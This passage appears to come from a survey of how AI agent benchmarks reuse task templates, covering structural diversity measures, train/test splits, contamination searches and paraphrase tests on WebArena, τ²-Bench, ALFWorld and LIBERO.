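*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses the same distance alongside three others to compare how different agents behave on the same tasks. The Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard similarity) compares the sets of consecutive action pairs. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares how often each type of action occurs, ignoring order. The third measures how often two agents choose different first actions. All except this last measure can also be used to compare two tasks.

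| Measure | Invoice and rota tasks | Invoice and printing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: ROUGE-L F1 (higher means more alike) | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Normalised edit distance (lower means more alike) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard distance between action pairs (lower means more alike) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (lower means more alike) | 0 | 0.50 |

A filter based on wording would keep the invoice and rota tasks but could reject the printing task, the only one of the three with a new procedure.

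Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, applied structural measures to the whole of a corrected version of τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They defined coverage by the sequence of tool names in each task's reference solution, ignoring the wording of the request and the details that the agent fills in. They also took the shortest successful run by any agent on each task and counted the different sequences among these runs.

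| Domain | Tasks | Different sequences in reference solutions | Different sequences in the shortest successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Retail | 114 | 75 | 94 |
| Telecom | 114 | 94 | 107 |

The 50 airline tasks have only 30 different reference sequences, so many of them test a procedure that another task also tests. The agents' runs contain more different sequences, partly because an agent can look things up in a different order, or look up more than it needs, and still reach the right result. If no agent had completed a task, the reference solution took the place of a run. The telecom references include only actions that change something, so tasks that differ only in what the agent has to look up count as the same.

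The figure of 30 may also exaggerate the repetition. The average length of the airline sequences and the number of tool pairs in them imply that 6 to 10 tasks have no tool calls in their reference solution. These are probably requests that the agent should refuse. They all count as one sequence, although refusing a refund and refusing a change of passenger may depend on different rules.

Tasks with the same sequence can also differ a lot in difficulty. An agent may call the same tools to change a booking whether the customer gives the booking number or only a vague description that fits three flights. When Keren and colleagues added such complications, success rates fell by 36% to 55%, even though the reference sequences stayed the same. A shared sequence is therefore a reason to compare two tasks more closely before treating one as redundant.

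### Choosing what counts as a different action

Ordinary edit distance treats every replacement as equally large. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for flights with one stop costs the same as replacing it with a cancellation. Keren and colleagues found that this put unlike sequences together when they grouped them, so they set the costs by hand:

- 0.33 if both tools only read data, or both change it, and their names begin with the same word
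- 0.66 if both tools read or both change data, but their names begin with different words
- 1 if one tool reads data and the other changes it, and for any insertion or deletion

Replacing "send" with "print" in the invoice task would cost 0.66, since both actions change something. Keren and colleagues judged the groups formed with these costs to be more coherent, but only qualitatively and in the examples they inspected. The distance also depends on how programmers named the tools. If the name of one of the two flight searches began with "find" instead of "search", the cost of replacing one with the other would double.

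The weighted distance isn't divided by sequence length, so longer sequences tend to have larger distances. A rise in the average distance between tasks may therefore be partly due to longer tasks.

Another of their measures is distinct-n with tool names in place of words, and it has the same problem with length. Their new retail tasks contained 127 different pairs of consecutive tools, compared with 65 in the original set, but the ratio of different pairs to all pairs fell from 0.15 to 0.12. The new sequences were more than twice as long, so they repeated common pairs more often. The new set therefore looks more varied by raw count but less varied by ratio.

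Counting tools is simpler and can be done for any benchmark that records tool calls, but it misses differences in order. A set could use every tool while each task followed the same pattern of one search and one calculation. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate training tasks from a pool of 373 tools. They aim to vary how much of the pool the tasks use, which tools are available in each task, and how the tools are used, such as looking something up and then analysing it instead of only looking it up. They don't regard a new name in an old question as structural diversity.

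Using tools evenly doesn't guarantee varied procedures either. Keren and colleagues compared 100 airline sequences from their own method with 100 that a language model wrote directly. The model's sequences used the tools slightly more evenly, but 56 of them were distinct, compared with 68 from Keren and colleagues' method.

All of these measures need a list of actions, and its level of detail affects the result. A customer-service agent calls named tools, so its sequences are short and easy to compare. An agent that operates a desktop produces clicks at screen coordinates, so two runs of the same task would look different if a window had moved. But recording only "click" and "type" would make most desktop tasks look alike. Designers would have to label actions at a level between these, such as "open the file" or "send the message", and report their labelling method with the scores.

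## How agents gain from templates seen before

When two tasks require the same steps, an agent that has already seen one has an advantage on the other. The advantage can come from training on other variants of the template, from notes the agent saved during similar tasks, or from procedures that developers wrote for the kinds of task they expected. A success rate doesn't show which of these helped, or how much.

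### Training on other variants

*MAG* trained a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, on 407 WebArena tasks and tested it on another 174. A different agent had already completed all 581 tasks. The model first imitated correct demonstrations of the training tasks. It then attempted those tasks on the live sites, with a reward for each success, and also learned from successful runs by GPT-5.5.

The small model's net gain from reinforcement learning came entirely from test tasks that share a template with a training task, as the table shows.

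| Agent | Familiar templates (159 tasks) | Held-out templates (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 11 completed (6.9%) | 1 completed |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 22 completed (13.8%) | 1 completed |
| GPT-5.5, with no training on these tasks | 58 completed (36.5%) | 7 completed |

*MAG* reports that the other commercial models also kept up their success rates on the held-out templates, but gives no separate figures for them.

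The small model's results are still weak evidence of memorisation, because the 95% interval for 1 success in 15 tasks runs from roughly 1% to 30%. If training had helped equally on both groups, the expected gain on the held-out tasks would have been one task. An agent with a true success rate of 13.8% would complete at most one task in 15 about 37% of the time. *MAG* advises reading the gain as "largely within template generalization". That is the safer reading, because the results don't show that the gain extends further.

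Seeing other variants did not by itself raise the model's success rate, which rose only with reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, 97% of the model's steps were valid actions, up from 19%, but its overall success rate was 6.9%, compared with 8.0% before any training.

*MAG* also argues that reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities rather than just making it more consistent. With six attempts at each task, the model went from completing 14.4% of tasks at least once to completing 21.3%. But 91% of the test tasks have familiar templates, so the new abilities could be knowledge of those templates.

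### Gains on unfamiliar procedures

Training can help with unfamiliar templates too, at least in a simpler environment. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines a template as a procedure and a set of tools. In one template, the agent calls a tool to get a list of numbers, applies one tool to the even numbers and another to the odd ones, and combines the results with a fourth. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so general knowledge is little help.

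The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates. The reward depended mostly on how well the model followed the procedure, and partly on its answer. They then tested it on 12 full-size templates, grouped by their relation to the training templates.

| Relation to training | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simplification: training included a simpler version of the procedure | 30.0% | 73.3% | 43.3 |
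| Motif overlap: training included parts of the procedure in other combinations | 4.2% | 49.5% | 45.3 |
| No coverage: nothing in training had the same structure | 13.3% | 46.7% | 33.4 |

If the model had only memorised the training templates, the gain in the last row should be close to zero. Elkoussy and Perez consider this row their strongest evidence of transferable skill. However, the group averages fit the overall average only if the no-coverage group has about 30 of the 360 runs, as many as one template contributes. The row therefore seems to describe a single template, with 4 correct runs before training and 14 after.

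A separate test used 39 tasks from two templates left out of training, and accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. On new variants of the training templates, it rose from 4.8% to 67.5%, so familiarity may have added to the gain. When the familiar procedures had an optional extra tool call at the start or end, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 46.0%, even though the training data included such additions. The model may have relied on exact sequences, or longer procedures may just be harder.

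Part of the improvement on the full-size templates came from the model learning not to cycle through the tools without making progress, which helps on any template and has little to do with learning procedures. The untrained model often cycled this way, and its runs averaged 50.5 tool calls. After training, the average was 9.1.

These findings are consistent with the pattern in *MAG*. An arithmetic tool works the same way in every procedure, whereas an agent trained on WebArena may learn where to find the shop's sales report, which helps only with tasks that need it. Elkoussy and Perez tested one small model with artificial tools, so it is unclear how far their result applies to websites.

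### Saving notes for later tasks

An agent can also learn from earlier tasks without any change to its model. After a task, the agent program saves a hint or a workflow (a list of steps that worked). For a new task, the program finds the most similar saved entry and adds it to the prompt.

Some of these memories have the same form as benchmark templates. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes MOBIMEM, a memory that stores a fixed order of steps with slots for the details. The system creates an entry when it is given a new class of task, and developers can write entries in advance for common tasks. Such a memory suits a benchmark built by filling slots unusually well, because one entry could cover every variant of a template.

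The benefit of retrieving a hint can be modest. In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 165 WebArena tasks and built a bank of hints from the other 647. The agent completed 27.1% of the test tasks without hints and 31.4% with the most similar hint from the bank. It completed 43.1% when a second model, trained on the bank and on the results of its own hints, for each task either wrote a new hint or gave none.

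A retrieved hint can mislead the agent even when it comes from a closely matching task. In one example, the task involved the top three entries in a list, but the retrieved hint came from a task about the top two and was to read the first two rows. The newly written hint had the correct number, three. In ten tasks, the agent succeeded both on its own and with the second model's help, but failed with the retrieved hint.

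The same study includes a test in which every template was familiar. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, has 33 templates, and Wang and colleagues used 20 variants of each for training and 10 others for testing. Retrieval raised success only from 42.0% to 42.6%, while the second model raised it to 50.3%. Notes on other variants of a template therefore don't guarantee a large gain, and the 50.3% is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new template.

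*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) tested whether memory helps beyond a single template. On the full WebArena benchmark, the agent could save a workflow from one task and reuse it on another from the same template. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on a subset with one randomly chosen task from each template. The gains persisted, so they did not come only from reusing workflows within a template. They could still come from steps that several templates share, such as finding a user's profile.

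*WISE-Flow* (2026) applied a looser version of this test to customer-service agents. With workflows from the same task excluded, the agent remained competitive using those from other tasks. This rules out replaying a stored solution, but the other tasks could still be variants of the same template.

Agents that rely on stored patterns can make mistakes when the software changes. In *Experience Rot* (2026), the final task depended on something the agent could learn from an earlier one. Agents succeeded 3–10% of the time without the earlier task and 97–100% of the time with valid experience. When the experience was out of date, success fell to 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. The agents' first entry usually had the right content, such as the right participants, so they had understood the request, but many of their notes recorded a field or value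 from the old version.

This is clearly pattern memorisation, but the effect is probably larger than on most benchmarks because the researchers designed the tasks to be nearly impossible without experience.

### Procedures written by developers

Developers can supply the pattern themselves, as they did for STeP, the agent described earlier that uses a fixed web-address ending for user profiles. STeP scored more than ten points above the next agent on the 2024 WebArena leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues point out that small risks of failure add up when an agent depends on many such routines. For example, if each routine works 98% of the time, an agent that makes 20 calls will succeed on all of them only 67% of the time.

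A lighter version gives the agent advice for each type of task. *Surfer 2* (2025) added short starting prompts for different categories of WebArena task, an idea loosely based on OpenAI's practice of writing prompts for each site. This is sensible for a company that uses an agent on known websites. But the resulting score measures the agent together with its preparation, so someone with other websites would have to repeat the preparation to get a similar result.

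### What to hold out

The usual defence is to test an agent on material that neither it nor its developers have seen. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. They classified 17 benchmarks by what their designers seemed to want to measure.

| What the benchmark measures | What designers should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
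|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples with changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks across several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The last column includes benchmarks that had no held-out set but whose designers had said they would add one. Seven of the 17 had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one.

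In 2024, the main example of an agent gaining from familiar templates was one with hand-written routines. Since then, more agents have trained on benchmark tasks or saved notes about them, so researchers have had to create their own training and test sets. This has made overlap more visible, and papers such as *MAG* now count the templates that appear in both sets. But WebArena has no standard split, and each team's choice of split affects how much an agent can gain from templates it has already seen.

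A random split assigns each task to training or testing individually, so most templates end up in both sets. If 70% of tasks go into training and a test task has three other variants, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of them is in the training set. Some researchers want this overlap. For one of its benchmarks, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) chose 150 training tasks and 60 test tasks that cover every task type, to test agents on new variations within each type. This is a reasonable test for an agent whose future work will closely resemble its past work.

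A template-level split puts all variants of a template in either the training set or the test set. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) gets a similar comparison by sorting its 165 WebArena test tasks into 117 whose templates appear in training and 48 whose templates don't. With 48 tasks, the margin of error at a 50% success rate is about 14 points, which is wide but much narrower than with 15 tasks. For WorkArena, the same study separates new types of task within a familiar category from a new category, filtering lists.

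Researchers first have to agree on what a template is. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* counts 190 templates in WebArena, not 241, and Zhou and colleagues drew the tasks for their human test from 170 templates. If one team treats two phrasings as separate templates and another treats them as one, a task that the first team considers held out could be familiar by the second team's definition.

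Holding out whole templates also makes the test set less representative. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), which tests form reading rather than agents, has 100 documents for each of 70 templates. Its test set has 1,100 documents but only 11 templates, so each template adds about 9 points to its subject's share of the test. Forms about education and student services make up 8% of the training set and 27% of the test set. The test set also has no very simple or very complex layouts.

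A site-level split holds out entire websites, so knowing the menus and addresses of the training sites doesn't help on the test. Mind2Web, an older collection of web tasks, has separate tests for new sites, new domains, and new tasks on familiar sites. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) kept these settings when it sampled tasks from Mind2Web. For three other benchmarks, it took about 20% of the tasks from each site or category for training, so the test used sites or categories already seen in training.

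WebArena has only six sites, so an agent's results on one or two held-out sites would be weak evidence of how it handles websites in general. Tasks on a new site can also use familiar templates, since "find the cheapest [item]" works in any shop. To test an agent on both unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar sites, designers have to hold out templates as well as sites.

For agents with a memory, the rule also has to apply when the agent looks up stored records. *FocusMem* (2026) compares each record with the current task by task number, specific instance, and instruction template, with the details replaced by slots. If any of these matches, the agent can't retrieve the record. This blocks records from variants with the same wording, but it would miss a paraphrase with a different sentence pattern unless the task number or instance matched.

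### How much evidence the variants provide

The earlier estimates for WebArena and MacAgentBench showed that related tasks give less precision than their number suggests, even if the agent has never seen their templates. The effective sample size is the number of independent tasks that would give equal precision. Let s² be the variance of the result on one task, and r the correlation between results on two variants of the same template. The average result over m variants then has a variance of

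(s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

For independent tasks, the variance would be s²/m, so the factor in brackets shows how much precision the correlation costs. Dividing the number of tasks n by this factor gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

WebArena has 812 tasks built from 241 templates, so the average number of tasks per template, m, is about 3.37. If the correlation between results on tasks from the same template, r, is 0.5, the effective sample size is 812 / (1 + 2.37 × 0.5), or about 372. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error is then 5.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 812 independent tasks.

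The value of 0.5 is illustrative but plausible. The estimate that MacAgentBench's 676 tasks gave about as much precision as 230 to 250 independent ones implies an r of about 0.6. The correlation also depends on the agent. An agent that has memorised some templates but not others will tend to pass or fail all the variants of a template together, which raises r and makes its score less precise.

The loss grows with the number of variants per template. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of tedious web tasks, has about 4.5 tasks per template. If r is 0.5, every 100 of its tasks would be equivalent to about 36 independent ones, compared with about 46 for WebArena.

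The formula assumes every template has the same number of variants. If the numbers differ, m should be the sum of the squared template sizes divided by n, which is larger than the ordinary average. For example, 50 tasks spread evenly over ten templates have an effective sample size of about 17 when r is 0.5. If one template instead has 41 of the tasks and the other nine have one each, the effective size is about 3. So 372 is too high for WebArena if its templates vary in size.

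Correlation can also affect conclusions about training. *MAG* reports an overall gain of 6.3 points for the small model, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 11.5, calculated by repeatedly resampling tasks as if they were independent. If the gains are concentrated in certain templates, resampling whole templates would give a wider interval, and an interval about a fifth wider would include zero.

*WebArena Verified* averages results within each template first and then across templates, so that a template with many variants doesn't dominate the score. If an agent completes all ten variants of one template and neither of the two variants of another, its success rate is 83% by task but 50% by template. The spread between templates also gives a more realistic margin of error. Averaging by template doesn't correct for different templates that require the same steps.

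The audited benchmark also includes a hard subset of 137 tasks, which cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%. The precision of results on this subset depends on both the number of tasks and the number of templates they come from. Not every user of the benchmark reports averages by template. *Web$hell* (2026), for example, describes its measure as the task success rate over the 789 tasks that its researchers could reproduce.

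### Searching training data for test tasks

When the training data and the test come from different sources, there may be no template labels to compare. In that case, researchers search the training text for passages from the test. Two studies from late 2026 show how this works.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, generated 1,535 training tasks for agents that work in a command line. They compared these with 3,251 tasks and questions from 12 groups of benchmarks. No training task shared a run of 13 words or symbols with any of the benchmark items. To find looser matches, they also scored shared five-word runs and shared vocabulary, and looked for short matches in mathematical notation.

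They gave the full texts of the 190 highest-scoring pairs to a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its instructions were fairly strict, since a task with the same structure and different names still counted as contaminated. The model classified no pairs as contaminated or uncertain.

This is good evidence against copied tasks and refilled templates, because the closest pairs had very little wording in common. It is weaker evidence against thorough paraphrases, because out of almost five million possible pairs, the reviewer saw only those selected for shared words or symbols. The reviewer was also told not to count common tools or work patterns by themselves as contamination. That is a sensible definition of copying, but it means the check can't rule out structural overlap.

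Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used stricter rules for wording. They work at Surge AI, the company that built the training data and four of the twelve main benchmarks. They trained separate versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model on five datasets, and compared each benchmark with the data behind the version it tested. Their check flagged a test item if

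- eight-word runs shared with a single training example covered more than half of the item, or
- more than half of the item's eight-word runs appeared anywhere in the training text.

They also counted items that shared any run of 13 words. To test the search, they planted 28 training passages in benchmark items, and it found all of them.

Different rules give different results for the opening sentences of WebArena's Tasks 107 and 108. Each sentence has 12 words, and the two share the first eight, "Get the monthly count of successful orders from". A search for 13-word runs can't match them. Mehta and Chen's first rule would flag the overlap because the shared run covers two thirds of the sentence. Their second rule would not, because the shared run is only one of the sentence's five eight-word runs. All three tests would miss a paraphrase such as "How many sales went through each month?"

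Mehta and Chen judged three of the 75 items in ComplexConstraints, a test of following detailed instructions, to be near-duplicates of training prompts. Neither of the eight-word rules had flagged any of the three. Only two items in the benchmark shared a 13-word run with the training text, so at least one of the near-duplicates had no such run. Removing the three items reduced the gain from training from 8.2 to 7.1 points, so they explain little of the gain.

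The search for 13-word runs also falsely flagged 27 of the 65 tasks in HANDBOOK.md, a test of office work under written rules. The matching text was only stock strings such as field names and timestamps. Leaving out the 27 tasks reduced the gain from 12.8 to 11.0 points.

For some kinds of data, the researchers avoided the problem by removing whole sources. They dropped every software task from any repository that also appears in one of three coding benchmarks, which is equivalent to a site-level split. They also removed charts and documents that matched those in two of the tests.

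Text matching can't detect whether a model is familiar with the agent program that connects it to its tools. The version trained on software tasks gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line benchmark, when it ran in a program also used in training. In a different program, it gained 1.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.4. The intervals for the two gains overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but we would also expect a difference like this if some of the gain depended on the familiar program.

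These searches also miss cases where two sets of tasks share a setup but not wording. The tool-use training tasks and those in AutomationBench, a test of office automation, both take place in simulated companies with mail, chat and files, but no 13-word run appears in both sets. After training, the share of AutomationBench tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or the chat program fell from 74% to 41%, and its success rate rose by 12.7 points. The model might have learned a good general habit, or only that tasks of this kind tend to have a rule hidden in a message.

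Mehta and Chen have some evidence that the model learned a general habit of looking for information before acting. Another version of the model, trained only on questions about PDF documents, with no inbox or chat program, also began to check messages more often on AutomationBench and gained 8.0 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from this habit, which doesn't require familiarity with the benchmark's tasks.

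## What rewording the same task does to success rates

The most direct way to test whether an agent depends on a task's wording is to reword the instruction while keeping the starting state and the check the same. Success rates often fall when researchers do this, in some cases by more than half. The agent may have memorised the original wording, but the new instruction may also be harder to understand or ask for something slightly different.

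### Household tasks in new words

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent reads a description of what it can see, such as the contents of a drawer it has just opened, and chooses one action at a time. All the instructions come from 12 templates, two for each of six types of task, so an agent that trains on ALFWorld is tested on sentence patterns it has already seen.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, built ALFWorld-Para to measure how much agents rely on these patterns. They took 226 instructions and reworded each in 29 ways, which gave 6,554 paraphrases. Two kinds of rewording change the names of the objects, nine change how the sentence expresses the action, and the other 18 combine the two. These are some of the paraphrases of "put a book in sidetable":

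| Change | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Longer object names | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Object synonyms | put a novel in the end table |
| Two linked actions | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the paraphrases, and a language model filtered them. Three people then compared a sample of 328 paraphrases with the originals. After settling the disagreements, the researchers judged that 97.3% described the same task. They kept the nine doubtful ones in the benchmark, including some that used "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg.

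Eight of the agents were trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, using four methods (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA) on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Five other models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, had no such training and worked from a prompt alone. The table leaves out the 1.5-billion-parameter agents.

| Agent | Original instructions | All paraphrases | Relative drop | Paraphrases with object synonyms |
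|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B, trained | 95.8% | 61.8% | 35.5% | 12.1% |
| StraTA-7B, trained | 92.1% | 62.5% | 32.1% | 15.0% |
| PPO-7B, trained | 86.0% | 49.8% | 42.1% | 10.6% |
| GRPO-7B, trained | 75.8% | 50.9% | 32.8% | 19.7% |
| The same 7B model before training | 24.2% | 15.3% | 36.8% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B), prompted | 80.7% | 63.8% | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1% | 60.1% | 26.8% | 31.7% |
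| Phi-4 (14B), prompted | 63.9% | 49.0% | 23.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 54.0% | 29.0% | 46.3% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 31.4% | 17.8% | 43.3% | 2.8% |

Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate on the paraphrased instructions. GiGPO-7B's lead over Qwen3-14B, a prompted model twice its size, fell from 13.7 points on the original instructions to 1.7 points on the paraphrases. PPO-7B went from 10.2 points ahead of GRPO-7B to 1.1 points behind.

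The small gaps on the paraphrases may be due to chance. All 6,554 paraphrases come from 226 tasks, and if the paraphrases of each task succeeded or failed together, the margin of error for each agent would be about 6 points. The large drops are well outside that margin.

Object synonyms cause most of the drop in success rate. GiGPO-7B completed 89.2% of tasks when the paraphrase reworded only the action, and 86.8% when the paraphrase made the object names longer but kept the original words. With object synonyms, it completed 12.1%. Ten of the 29 kinds of rewording include these synonyms, so the overall success rate of 61.8% depends on the mix of rewordings the designers chose. Without those ten, it would have been about 88%.

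Doubtful synonyms can't explain such a fall. Even if all nine doubtful paraphrases were among the roughly 113 in the sample that use synonyms, they would make up about 8% of those 113.

Training on ALFWorld's templates did not clearly increase the share of successes that agents lost when tasks were reworded. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model lost 37% of its successes when the instructions changed, while the four trained versions lost between 32% and 42%. With synonyms, it lost 82% before training and between 74% and 88% afterwards. The trained agents lost much more in percentage points, 25 to 36 compared with 9, but their success rates were also much higher before the rewording.

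So memorising ALFWorld's wording in training can't explain the whole effect, and some of the paraphrases must be harder. One weakness of this comparison is that ALFWorld has been public since 2021, so the untrained models may have seen its templates in the web pages and code they learned from.

### Agents that knew the word but left the object

Kim, Song and colleagues tested whether training on a few templates had made the agents forget what the synonyms meant. They showed each model a list of ALFWorld's 82 object types and asked which one each of the benchmark's 111 synonyms referred to, phrasing the question in five ways. The trained 7B agents chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before training. Guessing would be correct 1.2% of the time. Most of the synonyms they always missed were rare expressions, such as "range eye" for a stove burner.

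The researchers then looked at the steps at which an agent could see the right object and had not yet taken it, and calculated the share at which the agent took it. For the trained agents, this share was over 90% with the original names and between 20% and 56% with synonyms. Some of the trained agents did worse with synonyms than the untrained 7B model, whose share was 41.3%.

Leaving the object alone is not always a mistake, because an agent that needs a "novel" and finds a "book" can't know whether an unopened drawer contains something labelled "novel". In training, the name in the instruction always matched a label exactly, so continuing to search was the better choice. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem by showing the model every label at once.

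A further experiment used a program called BINDIntent to change the instruction while leaving the agent unchanged. The program compares each object name in the instruction with the labels the agent has seen so far. As the agent explores more rooms and a better match becomes less likely, the program becomes more likely to replace the name with the closest label. With this program, GiGPO-7B's success rate on instructions with synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%. Restoring familiar labels recovered more than half of the loss, which is strong evidence that the agent depended on the exact names of objects.

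A simpler program immediately replaced object names with the closest visible label. With this program, GiGPO-7B's success rate on paraphrases that kept the original object names fell from 89.2% to 62.5%, because the program sometimes swapped a correct name for a similar one before the agent had found the right object. Even an agent that understood every word would therefore still have to deal with uncertainty about objects it hadn't seen.

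Kim, Song and colleagues found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. Their trained agents scored 50.9 on average with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with reworded actions, and 29.9 with object synonyms. In both environments, the agents handled most new sentence forms well, so a benchmark designer who rewrote the sentences but kept the nouns would have missed most of the drop in performance.

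### A matcher that recognised only its own sentences

How memorisation works is easier to see in a program that matches text by fixed rules. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) studied agents that answer questions by writing database queries. Many questions followed a repeated form, such as asking how many orders a certain customer had placed. They replaced the agent with a script for each form and a rule that decided whether a new question fitted the script.

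Each rule recognised held-out questions with new values, such as a different customer. But the rules recognised none of the 40 questions that asked the same things in different words. A second set, which a language model had written from examples, also recognised none. The rules contained phrases copied almost word for word from the examples, such as "more than N orders", and rejected any question without them.

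Weber and Taneja then replaced the rules with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It received descriptions of the scripts but never saw the example sentences. It recognised 39 of the 40 paraphrases, and 38 of those led to the right answer. For the other recognised paraphrase, it looked for a category called "product-category" instead of "product", and the query returned 0 instead of 19. The scripts were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from how the system matched the request.

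This is the clearest case of pattern memorisation among the studies here, since anyone can read the rule and see why it fails. It also confirms that filling a template with new values is a poor test for memorisation, because the rules passed that test perfectly. But Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, the company behind the method, and wrote the questions themselves in a very regular style. When a rule rejects a question, their system passes it to a full agent, so the rejection does little harm.

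Matching by meaning introduced other errors. The researchers wrote 80 more questions close to the limits of what the scripts could handle. The language model accepted 50 of them, and 13 of those led to a wrong answer. In nine of the 13, it had chosen the right script but given it the wrong details.

### When the scene gives away the task

Robot policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, can pass a rewording test without relying on the instruction. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in groups of ten, which is also one of the datasets whose repetitive language Wanna and colleagues audited. A policy usually trains on one fixed sentence per task and is then tested on the same sentences. In many of the tasks, the objects and their positions are enough to identify what to do.

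*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on altered versions of these tasks. Some changes cut scores from above 90% to zero. Scores fell most when the researchers moved objects or changed the task, for example by joining two familiar tasks into one. With the objects moved in the LIBERO-Goal group, π0.5 still completed 38% of its attempts, while the other two completed none.

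Corrupting the instruction had much less effect. In one example, the original instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced this instruction with "xxx", the robot arm made nearly the same movements. It also reached for the dressing bottle's usual position after they had removed the bottle.

These policies had memorised scenes and movements, and in the salad dressing task the instruction hardly mattered. A policy that ignores its instruction will score the same however the instruction is reworded, so a steady score is not evidence of understanding. *LIBERO-PRO* makes this point about its own results, but it also describes the policies as severely sensitive to small changes in phrasing. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they come from different policies or tasks. The evidence from nonsense instructions is also limited because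 it consists of illustrated examples without success rates.

### Ignoring the words or depending on their form

A paraphrase test is more informative if researchers first check whether the policy uses its instruction at all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* by giving a policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene. If the policy still carries out the original task, the scene alone was enough to determine what it did. Adding a few irrelevant words to the instruction is another useful test. The table shows the results expected from three kinds of policy.

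| What the policy does with its instruction | Given another task's instruction | Given a paraphrase | Given a few irrelevant extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Does the original task | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Depends on its exact form | Does the other task | Often fails | May fail |
| Uses its meaning | Does the other task | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A real policy can combine these, for example by using the scene for some tasks and the words for others. Li, Tan and colleagues compared three policies on all four groups of LIBERO tasks and found that paraphrases lowered success only where the policy needed the instruction. The original OpenVLA relied on the instruction for almost all its success in every group. Two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, lost success only on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them.

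LIBERO-Goal is therefore a good basis for a paraphrase benchmark, and *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The benchmark has 4,092 paraphrases of LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions and keeps everything else the same. All seven policies tested did worse on the paraphrases. Their success rates fell by between 22.8 points (Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from 98.8% to 76.0%) and 51.9 points (VLA-Adapter, from 98.2% to 46.3%).

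As in ALFWorld-Para, the names of objects mattered most. Depending on the policy, success was 20 to 51 points lower when a paraphrase replaced an object's name than when it kept the name. Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that a policy can often infer the action from the object, because a robot can do only a few things with, say, a stove. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks barely changed how far its score fell, with drops of 32.4 and 33.2 points for the two versions.

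The size of the drop also depends on how far a paraphrase departs from the original. Kim, Kim and colleagues define the distance between the two sentences as

distance = 1 − (K + T) / 2.

K measures how well the important words in the two sentences match, using embedding similarity. T measures how similar the sentences' grammatical structures are, based on the number of edits that turn one into the other. When successes on distant paraphrases count for more, VLA-Adapter's score falls from 46.3 to 36.1, while π0.5's falls from 71.4 to 65.4. VLA-Adapter's successes were therefore more concentrated than π0.5's among sentences close to the training ones.

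To find out why attempts failed, the researchers compared the robot arm's path in each failed attempt with the average path of successful ones. Between 80% and 96% of the failures were far from that average, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy had misidentified the task. That is plausible, but the measure doesn't show which task the policy was attempting, and a policy that hesitated or wandered would also end up far from the average path.

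The overall scores depend mostly on paraphrases that change both the action and the object, which tend to be the hardest. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 2,963 of the 4,092 paraphrases are of this kind, while 870 change only the action and 259 change only the object. The paraphrases also cover only ten tasks, so one task that is especially difficult for a policy can lower its score by up to ten points.

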